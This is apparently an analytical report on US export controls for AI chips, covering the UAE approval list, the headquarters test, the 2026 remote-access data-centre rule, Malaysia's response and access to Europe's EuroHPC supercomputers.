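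Before their approval runs out, G42 and Core42 can either become American companies or apply to stay on the list. Other UAE companies may also apply. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which helped vet data centres under the 2024 programme, have no formal part in the decision.

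| | Data-centre programme, 2024 | UAE list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Operators in most countries where chips needed a licence | Companies in the UAE |
| Who decides | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Commerce, after consulting State and the national security adviser |
| Duties in the published text | Security plans, half-yearly inventory and customer reports, on-site reviews | Ordinary export law, with no special inventory or customer reports |
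| Expiry | None fixed, but BIS could revoke status | April 2027 for G42 and Core42, none fixed for the American companies |

The UAE's main promise is to run effective export controls of its own. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion. The individual approvals may carry further conditions that BIS has not published, but an outsider cannot tell from the regulation what G42 has promised about its customers or security.

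The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons that went well beyond data-centre security. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's standing as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The regulation also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, at a saving of $950.

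### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has no equivalent list. It signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, around the time of Humain's licence, and Humain has kept expanding its plans since. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports an 84-megawatt expansion in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain did not name. The full 84 megawatts would run between 47,000 and 65,000 chips at the power consumption Woodward and Rogoyski estimate for a large cluster, or fewer if Humain installs newer chips that draw more power.

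Qatar seems to have followed the Emirati pattern. According to iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), it can import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, with 100,000 for the local company Qai and 200,000 for data centres run by American companies. These figures are provisional because iFynx is a web agency and warns that Washington has not published all the details.

In both the UAE and Qatar, American operators get most of the chips and local companies get a minority. The host country gains data centres, jobs and nearby computing power, but American companies decide how to use much of the hardware. This is probably the deals' main security feature for the US government, because it can put pressure on Microsoft or Oracle at home.

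The figures for all three countries are ceilings or plans, not counts of chips delivered. Exporters file shipment details with the US government, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the government keeps these filings confidential for commercial and security reasons. Congress and the public therefore cannot easily check whether deliveries have stayed within the announced limits.

### Export packages, Pax Silica and company promises

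Two other American initiatives can look like membership schemes for chip buyers, but neither gives a buyer a right to chips.

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. It mainly vets the sellers, who must still comply with export controls, so a customer in Riyadh that buys a selected package needs the same chip licence as before.

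Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026. Members promise to cooperate on investment and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers.

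Singapore's experience shows that joining Pax Silica does little for a chip buyer. Having an American parent helped a data centre there more than the country's membership did. Less than a year after Singapore signed, BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going there. Morrison Foerster explain that the requirement does not apply to qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent.

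Companies can also offer their own assurances, as G42 did in February 2026 with its Assurance Compute Framework. Such a framework may help persuade officials, and it gives customers commitments to hold the company to. But BIS can enforce those commitments only if it makes them conditions of an approval, and the July regulation does not mention G42's framework.

### Published rules or negotiated deals

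A company that wants to invest in a data centre needs to know which rules will apply for years ahead. The 2025 programme appeared to offer that certainty, with a published list of requirements and a schedule of caps through 2027, but BIS set it aside with a press release. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

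The negotiated deals are not clearly better. G42's approval lasts just under nine months, much less than the working life of a data centre. The American companies on the list have approvals with no expiry date, which gives investors another reason to prefer those companies as operators.

Bilateral deals do give Washington more to bargain with. Under the 2024 programme, an operator could offer better security and its government could offer assurances, but there was little else to trade. In the UAE, the United States has rewarded military help and investment, and has kept G42 under a deadline. The Jerusalem Post reported the reward for military help under the headline *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. Belfield wanted chip access to be an incentive for good AI regulation, but a government that earns access by helping in a war has no particular reason to regulate AI better, and the United States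 would find it awkward to cut off a military partner over a data-centre violation.

Supporters of the deal say it also improves security. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the change on these grounds and called some of the commentary about it inaccurate. Core42 benefits directly from the decision, but the argument has some force because a short list of large recipients is easier to watch than hundreds of small resellers, and most of the listed companies are American.

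Even so, the 2024 programme was stronger on verification, because it required operators to report their inventories and customers twice a year. BIS might have struggled to use these reports. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would be enough. But inspectors who have an inventory can at least check it against the hardware in the racks. BIS could easily have written the same reporting duties into the UAE regulation, and G42 would probably have accepted them.

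Favouritism is the most serious complaint about the deals. In one sentence of the July regulation, BIS states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

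The investment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment. The UAE has strategic value to Washington, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also points to the revenue that American technology companies stand to gain. But BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, and without published criteria it is hard to rule out an improper one. BIS also did not explain how it chose the eight American companies, which exclude other large AI developers such as Anthropic.

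Published rules do not entirely remove this problem. BIS also gave a poor explanation of its 2025 list of favoured countries, and its approval letters for validated end users could set different conditions for each recipient. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it complained that the tiers had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to the compliance company Kharon. Bilateral deals spare those countries a formal ranking, but governments without a deal can still see what the UAE received.

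On the whole, the 2024 programme was better designed to keep chips with trusted users. It required every applicant to answer the same questions, involved more departments and produced regular reports. The deals have been better at getting large data centres built quickly and winning concessions from wealthy partners, which seem to be the results the administration wanted most.

The deadline for G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" may show how much the vetting matters, because the regulation does not define that phrase. If moving its corporate home to the United States is enough, G42 could keep its access without a fresh review, while the data centres and most of the people who run them stay in Abu Dhabi.

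## Sorting by headquarters: foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them to China. It can open a subsidiary in a country where chips need no licence and buy them there, or rent time on someone else's chips. Officials who check only where the chips will be located miss both. The United States dealt with subsidiaries in 2023 and with renting in November 2026, in both cases by considering where the customer's parent company has its headquarters rather than the customer's own address.

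### The parent-company rule of 2023

The chip controls of October 2022 depended mainly on destination. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them, in part by adding the headquarters test. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the company wanted to install them.

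The seller has to trace the buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent company. Suppose a Beijing company owned a holding company in Singapore, which owned a data-centre business in Malaysia that ordered 200 H100s. Sales to ordinary buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence in 2023, but this order would have needed one.

The test's obvious weakness is that a head office is easier to move than a data centre. If the founders of a Chinese company move its headquarters to Singapore and put no parent company above it, the company passes, even if most of its engineers and shareholders stay in China. BIS seems to be aware of this, and in its November 2026 rule it expects sellers and data centres to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. But the licence requirement still depends on headquarters, so a seller that finds a Chinese shareholder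 has reason to ask more questions but does not necessarily need to apply for a licence.

### A year of doubt

In 2025 BIS created doubt about whether the test still applied, more or less by accident. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In November 2023 BIS put the headquarters requirement in a section of the regulations about particular end users.
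2. In January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the requirement for the most powerful class of chips into a different section, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.
4. On 31 May 2026 it stated that the headquarters requirement had applied all along, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

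For a year, between the third step and the fourth, sellers had reason to wonder whether BIS had stopped enforcing everything in the section or only the parts that were new in 2025. The doubt covered only the most powerful chips, because BIS had left the requirement for a weaker class in its original place.

Officials and reporters disagree about whether this amounted to a loophole. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department "created the opening" with its May 2025 announcement. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report that Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) summarises. The officials have a decent legal case, since BIS never deleted the requirement and had not announced that Chinese subsidiaries could buy freely. But BIS took a year to settle the question,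 and until then sellers could plausibly read the rules as allowing these sales.

### What Chinese subsidiaries bought

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries abroad bought during that year, and NTD reports that the number is unclear. Outsiders cannot work it out from customs paperwork because exporters' shipment filings are confidential. Tech Times names Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X among the products that companies may have bought without a licence. It puts the gap at 18 months, which is too long if the gap began in May 2025.

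Individual allegations are not much help either. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, July 2026) reported allegations that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware while it developed Kimi K3. A company can get that access through a subsidiary's purchase, smuggling or renting, so the allegation alone does not show that a subsidiary bought anything. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026.

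However many chips there are, they are probably still running. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to go on using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". But it did not assure sellers that it would overlook past sales, and it pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own possible violations.

### Why renting was not an export

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent owns 2,000 H100s and rents them to a developer in Beijing for three months. The developer's engineers log in from China, upload their code and data, train a model and download the weights. The chips stay in Malaysia under the same owner throughout.

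Before November 2026, the United States generally did not object to companies renting out computing power remotely. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly allowed American companies to let foreign customers use a program on their servers, as long as the customers could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

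The opinions made sense for a system built around goods, since a cloud company ships nothing when it rents out a server. In 2009 the United States was also not trying to keep any particular class of chip from Chinese companies. Once it was, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy even one H100, while its parent in Beijing could rent thousands of them from the data centre next door.

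A reasonable argument for not restricting chip rentals is that the provider keeps the chips and can close the account, so a supplier country retains more control than it does over a sale. Rental fees also go to owners of American chips instead of supporting demand for Huawei's. But the provider loses its leverage over a customer once the customer has downloaded a trained model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

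Members of Congress tried to settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026, which then went to the Senate. House passage alone gave BIS no new powers.

If the Remote Access Security Act becomes law, BIS will be able to regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items directly. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that many people saw a gap in BIS's authority over cloud computing, and that the recent chip controls drew attention to the gap and helped the bill pass the House.

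The difference between regulating chips and regulating access to them matters most inside the United States. If a developer in Beijing rents chips in Virginia, the chips are not exported, because they never leave the country. BIS could regulate that rental under the bill. Its November 2026 rule covers only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so it appears not to cover the rental.

### The new control on data centres

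The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The full text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology.

BIS did not declare that renting is an export. It kept its attention on the chip and attached a condition to the chip's use, in a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a licence if all of the following are true:

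- It is exporting, re-exporting or transferring an advanced chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology.
- The chip will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, access to a significant amount of computing power.
- The amount is more than 12 million TPP.
- The company knows this at the time of the transaction.

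The location of the data centre makes no difference, so a site in Germany that rents to Alibaba is in the same position as one in Malaysia. Foreign-made products with little American content often fall outside US export rules, but Morrison Foerster explain that BIS does not let companies rely on this allowance when they know the chips are for a covered use.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, but it presumes denial for direct sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. A Malaysian company that wants to rent chips to ByteDance therefore has a better chance of approval than a ByteDance subsidiary that wants to buy the same chips for use in the same town.

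Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for what BIS calls commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption should spare much ordinary business, but the same chips can also train language models. An operator that relies on the exemption will need some way to tell what its customer is using the chips for.

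### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 758 H100s, or fewer than 380 Blackwell chips. It does not rise as chips improve, so the number of chips allowed will fall with each generation.

These 758 H100s are far too few to train a frontier model, at less than 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster used as a yardstick for large training runs. But they are enough to run a model for many users at once. Kimi K3 fits on 35 H100s at one byte per weight, so 758 could hold about 21 copies. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, which may explain why it chose such a low figure.

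TPP measures speed, so the threshold appears to depend on how many chips a customer can use at once, however long the contract lasts. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold while one who rents 800 for a day does not, even though the first gets more than 300 times as much computing done.

BIS adds up the power available across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Suppose that an operator has two sites in Malaysia, each of which rents 500 H100s to Chinese-owned clients:

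- Each site alone: 500 × 15,824 = 7,912,000 TPP, which is below the threshold.
- Both sites together: 2 × 7,912,000 = 15,824,000 TPP, which is above it.

If the sites run separately, the operator can receive more chips for them without a licence under § 744.24, as long as neither site exceeds 12 million. If software moves jobs between the two sites and keeps copies of the same data at both, the operator is over the limit. Chips rented to other customers do not count, so the operator could rent another 5,000 H100s to Indian or Japanese companies at the same sites and the total counted toward the limit would still be 15.8 million.

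The operator could get back under the limit by disconnecting the sites from each other. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the method for adding up computing across sites to draw much of the public comment. Separation would have little effect on a client running a chatbot, because each site can answer its own users. It would hurt a client that wants to train one model on all 1,000 chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

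A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated data centres, giving it 14,000 chips without putting any single provider above the threshold. If the developer's own software tied the sites together, a regulator might argue that they had become linked, but the operators might not know about one another. The rule is therefore likely to work better against large training runs than against the many smaller jobs that developers can split up.

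### What a seller has to know

American export rules define knowledge more broadly than everyday English does. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that ships 5,000 chips to a data centre whose website advertises to customers in Shenzhen will struggle to claim it didn't know.

BIS also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This is difficult when a customer rents through a reseller. The control covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean cloud company needs to ask who that company's customers are, which the company may regard as a trade secret.

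A seller can judge only what it knows on the day of the sale, but a data centre's customers change over time, so BIS also covered later changes of use. Suppose a Thai operator imports 2,000 H100s for local banks, loses half that business after a year and offers the spare 1,000 chips to a developer in Hangzhou. The chips stay where they are, but US rules count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. The operator must get a licence before it starts the new service, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

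Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one after that date "face future export restrictions". The wording is unusual because the penalty applies to future shipments. BIS cannot easily take back installed chips, but operators will need newer ones to stay in business.

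### Five more countries

BIS also added a requirement based on destination. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement came a week before the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

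Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The headquarters test therefore favours American companies as well as restricting Chinese ones. The Diffusion Rule had also given advantages to companies from 18 other destinations, but a Japanese or British operator in Malaysia now gets no such benefit.

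Each of the buyers below wants more than 12 million TPP of chips.

| Buyer and site | Licence needed to receive the chips? | Licence needed if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia | No, if the seller meets the reporting requirements | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Johor | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Johor | Yes | Yes |
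| Japanese company in Osaka | No | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka | Yes | Yes |

The American company's advantage ends when it takes on large Chinese clients, since § 744.24 applies to operators of every nationality. It can still order chips for its other customers without waiting for Washington, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply first. If diversion were the only concern, a careful Japanese operator should have been able to earn the same treatment. Excluding such operators probably also reflects the administration's wish for American companies to run more of the world's data centres, as in the Gulf deals.

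### The end of the Diffusion Rule

In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the classification for closed model weights. It restored the older requirements for countries it lists as national-security or missile-technology concerns and for countries under an arms embargo. It also restated that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence, which should end the argument that began in May 2025.

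BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which Morrison Foerster notes still covers every destination. The new control on data centres depends on this worldwide jurisdiction. Without it, BIS would have had a much weaker claim over a Taiwanese-made server that a Malaysian company sells to a Thai one.

The last main change affects companies that design their own chips. A Chinese firm that cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips might set up a design office in another country and order AI chips from a factory there. Factories already had to presume that an advanced processor from a designer without US approval was a restricted data-centre chip, unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show that a chip is not restricted, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

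### What Chinese developers could lose

The most specific estimate of the rule's effect comes from Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company usually releases a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The longer interval would matter because AI models go out of date within months.

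The estimate describes the worst case. The rule does not cut Moonshot off entirely, because BIS may grant licences and small rentals remain lawful without one. Moonshot could also look for chips inside China, though they are in short supply there. But a company that combines small rentals from many providers will train more slowly than one with a single large cluster, even with the same total number of chips.

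Other developers also seem to be in trouble. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship models from DeepSeek and Z.AI, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a similarly bleak outlook for the whole group. Both link the difficulties to the US government's rule and to American AI companies' efforts to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

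It is hard to say how much of this the rule caused. The News International published its report a week after the rule took effect, when existing rental services still had most of their 90 days left. Delays already visible by then more likely came from the companies' measures, or from data-centre owners who expected the rule and held back. A better test will be whether Moonshot and the others keep their usual schedules in the second half of 2027.

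### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's reaction is the best documented among the five countries. Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion).

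On 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that financing had already stalled for about half of the deals for planned Malaysian data centres, according to bankers. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity customers had signed up for across South-East Asia "may not happen". The source also said some operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed at the time, half of it for Chinese clients.

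These are guesses from people in the industry, and the damage will be uneven. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that financiers had become more selective but had not left the market. Projects with many Chinese customers will find it harder to borrow. Data centres that host social media and online shopping face less risk, partly because recommender systems are exempt. American operators may gain, since they can still get chips without the new country licence.

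Malaysia's government has cooperated on enforcement but been more defiant about investment. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American restrictions. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

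On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not extend them to companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar had told President Trump the same at a meeting in Manila. Anwar described the condition as a requirement that American companies export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule covers chips going into Malaysian data centres, so he may have meant a different part of the trade negotiations or conflated the two.

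Malaysia's consent barely affects the licence requirement. Anwar can welcome a Chinese company that wants to build a data centre in Johor, but the company still needs US permission to fill it with Nvidia chips. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the American export-control system.

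### Did BIS have the power?

BIS has a good argument for the part of the rule that covers new shipments. The seller is exporting something, so BIS is entitled to ask how it will be used. BIS has long required licences for goods that are safe in one use and dangerous in another, and a chip that will serve a Chinese developer fits that pattern.

BIS's position is weaker for chips that were already abroad. An operator that bought H100s lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese client ever since is not shipping anything or changing their use. BIS had also told the industry for almost 18 years that renting was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster write that the rule contains significant but "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. The operator could argue that it relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions,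 and that a new rule cannot make past rentals unlawful. The threat of future restrictions lets BIS put pressure on such an operator without winning that argument.

The Remote Access Security Act can support either side. Opponents of the rule can argue that Congress would not need to give BIS a power it already had. BIS can answer that the bill covers access itself, including access to chips in the United States, while the rule covers where exported chips go and how they are used there. Wiley takes a middle view, that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without abandoning it. On that reading, a foreign company may still rent computing power as a service, but supplying chips for that purpose needs permission.

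The rule's origin is odd too. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS will have to interpret and defend a text that it apparently did not write. It may also have trouble telling companies what counts as a "linked" data centre, and some operators' business now depends on the answer.

### Who can enforce it

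Enforcement may be a harder problem than authority. Mustaffa puts the combined maximum power demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, an average of roughly 200 megawatts each. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of power consumption for a large cluster, 758 H100s need between 1.0 and 1.4 megawatts. Inspectors would be looking for a customer that uses well under 1% of an average site's maximum demand.

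They would have to rely on records of who is buying chips in Malaysia, and Johari said on 1 December that the authorities lacked proper ones. The minister asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, and asked parliament "How do they expect us to enforce" the rules otherwise, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports.

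The request is reasonable. The US government probably already has much of that list in exporters' shipment filings, and it would be unfair to punish a country for tolerating evasion while withholding the information the country needs to stop it. Sharing the names has risks, though, because a leak could warn a company under investigation or reveal its purchases to competitors.

A list of importers would also not be enough, because it would show which companies received chips but not who rents them, and under § 744.24 the renter's parent company is what counts. Malaysia could collect information about renters itself. Johari said in November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would help with § 744.24 only if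 it also required operators to record who rents their chips and where those customers' parent companies are headquartered.

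## Joining by treaty: association with Europe's shared supercomputers

The American rules govern who may buy chips or rent them from private companies. European governments jointly own supercomputers, so they must decide who may use them. They buy and run these machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body set up in 2018 and based in Luxembourg. By October 2025 it had 36 participating states, according to *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025).

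A research team outside the EU can use the machines free of charge if its country has signed an association agreement and pays into the EU programme concerned. The most important programmes here are Horizon Europe, which funds research from 2021 to 2027, and Digital Europe, which pays for much of the hardware.

### Four layers of membership

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), most recently amended in January 2026, sets out the basic rules. They create four layers.

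| Layer | Time on the EU's share of the machines | Votes on EuroHPC's board | EuroHPC research grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member state | Yes | On general matters and on which machines to buy | Yes |
| Participating state outside the EU, such as the UK or Norway | Yes | On general matters, but not on which machines to buy or who hosts them | Only from programmes the country has joined |
| Associated country that has not joined EuroHPC | Yes | None, but it may send an observer | May take part, but without a participating state's matching money |
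| Outsider, such as the United States or China | Only if the board makes an exception | None | Usually at its own cost, where a call allows it |

The European Commission holds half the votes on the board, and no decision can pass without it. The states share the other half. On general matters, such as admitting new members and setting the rules for the EU's share of machine time, each state has an equal vote, worth about 1.4% of the total. Only EU members vote on which machines to buy and who hosts them. When the board awards the contract for a machine, or later sells the machine, states vote in proportion to what they have contributed to it.

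All 27 EU countries have the same standing, whereas the American rules of 2025 split them between tiers. The non-EU countries that can take part are also quite different from those Washington favours. The EU Grants' *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) lists 22 associated countries, including Ukraine, Israel, Türkiye, Tunisia and Egypt. A university in Cairo can therefore apply for time on a European supercomputer, although an Egyptian buyer needs an American licence for the kind of chips it uses. A university in Boston can apply only if EuroHPC's board decides that its case is justified and in the EU's interest.

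### How governments divide the machine time

Association gives a country access only to the EU's share of each supercomputer. That share depends on how much of the cost the EU has paid, up to a ceiling. The host country and its partners keep the rest.

| Facility | EU's maximum share of time | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% | Host country, or the group of states that paid for it |
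| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% | Host country, or the group of states that paid for it |
| Industrial-grade supercomputer | 35% | Host and its partners |
| AI gigafactory (planned) | 17% | States that contribute, and a private consortium |

The Czech machine Karolina is a mid-range example. EuroHPC allocates 35% of Karolina's capacity through its own calls, as IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina* explains, so a Norwegian or Turkish team competes for about a third of the machine. The terms for AI supercomputers became more generous in 2024, when governments agreed that the EU could pay up to half the cost of buying and running them, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI*.

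A group of states can also pay for a machine together and divide the national share among themselves. A non-EU participating state may join such a group, but the machine must be in an EU country. The UK, for example, could pay for part of a supercomputer in Finland and receive time on it in return, but it could not host one under the scheme.

### A British team, from 2021 to an award of time

Suppose a team at a British university wants to train a weather model on a EuroHPC machine. Its position has changed several times since Brexit.

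1. **2021 to 2023.** Horizon Europe starts without the UK, during a dispute over trade with Northern Ireland. The team has no claim to the EU's time on newly acquired machines. But it can still apply for several older ones, because the Brexit withdrawal agreement protected British access to projects that the EU had funded under the previous research programme, Horizon 2020. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* confirms this.
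2. **Association.** The UK joins Horizon Europe for budgets from 2024 onwards, and the team becomes eligible for the newer machines.
3. **13 May 2024.** The UK joins EuroHPC itself. The team can now bid for research grants from the part of EuroHPC that Horizon Europe funds, worth more than £770 million over 2021 to 2027, with matching money from the British government.
4. **Application.** The team chooses a type of access. Under the 2026 timetable published by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, a small allocation for testing code takes up to three weeks to approve. For a large project, the team applies by 4 September, waits up to four months while experts review the proposal, and gets a 12-month allocation if it succeeds.
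5. **Award.** The team pays nothing. It has to credit EuroHPC in its publications, help to publicise the work and submit a final report.

Joining EuroHPC therefore expanded British researchers' access to supercomputers less than the joining date suggests. The UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024) presented membership as a gain for British supercomputing, but acknowledged that researchers could already use the machines through Horizon Europe. Membership added grants and a vote, though British teams cannot receive money from Digital Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds infrastructure links, because the UK does not pay into either. Some funding calls in 2024 were also open only to EU countries, and the EU agreed to reimburse the UK when such restrictions applied to Horizon money.

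In May 2025 the British government sought a closer link by inviting research organisations to bid to host an "AI Factory Antenna". AI factories are EuroHPC sites that combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical support. An antenna lets a country without an AI factory partner with one elsewhere. The government offered up to £2.5 million, which the EU would match, according to the UK government's *Fresh UK-EU collaboration on AI to unlock new avenues for innovation*.

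### Switzerland's longer wait

The 2021 regulation listed Switzerland as a EuroHPC member on condition that it had an association agreement with at least one of the relevant EU programmes. Talks on a broader treaty between Switzerland and the EU had collapsed two months earlier, and no association followed. In March 2024 Swiss researchers became eligible for some European Research Council grants, and in December the EU widened this interim access. The association agreement that took legal effect in November 2025, covering all of Horizon Europe from the 2025 budget, met the condition for membership.

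Like the British, Swiss researchers were never shut out completely. Users in countries that had joined Horizon 2020, as Switzerland had, could still apply to use machines bought under EuroHPC's original 2018 rules. Switzerland had also helped pay for LUMI, the EuroHPC machine in Finland. EuroHPC's statutes let a former member keep its vote on decisions about any older machine it contributed to. While outside EuroHPC, Switzerland mainly lost access to the newer machines and the grants.

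In both cases, the obstacle was a dispute unrelated to technology security, and nobody had accused British or Swiss laboratories of leaking technology. Association is negotiated as part of a country's whole relationship with the EU, so a country can lose computing time because of a quarrel over fisheries, migration or trade. The risk returns each time a programme ends. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and its partners will need terms for whatever replaces it. Separately, EuroHPC's board can expel a member that does not meet its obligations, and a member can leave with six months' notice.

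### Does partial association bring machine time?

Canada, New Zealand and South Korea have joined only Pillar II of Horizon Europe, the part that funds research on global challenges and industrial competitiveness. Their terms include the programme's "institutionalised European partnerships", one of which is EuroHPC.

For supercomputers acquired after 2020, the regulation grants the EU's share of machine time to users in any country associated to Horizon Europe, and it does not require the country to join every part of the programme. EuroHPC JU repeats this rule in its guide for applicants and makes no exception for partial members. A laboratory in Toronto should therefore be able to apply for time on JUPITER, the large German machine.

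Its claim to LUMI is weaker because that machine falls under older rules, which give access to users in countries that had joined Horizon 2020. Canada, New Zealand and South Korea had not. EuroHPC JU also creates confusion by writing elsewhere in the same guide that organisations from participating states are eligible, which would exclude all three. The regulation takes precedence over the guide, but a Canadian team would be wise to ask about its eligibility before preparing a proposal.

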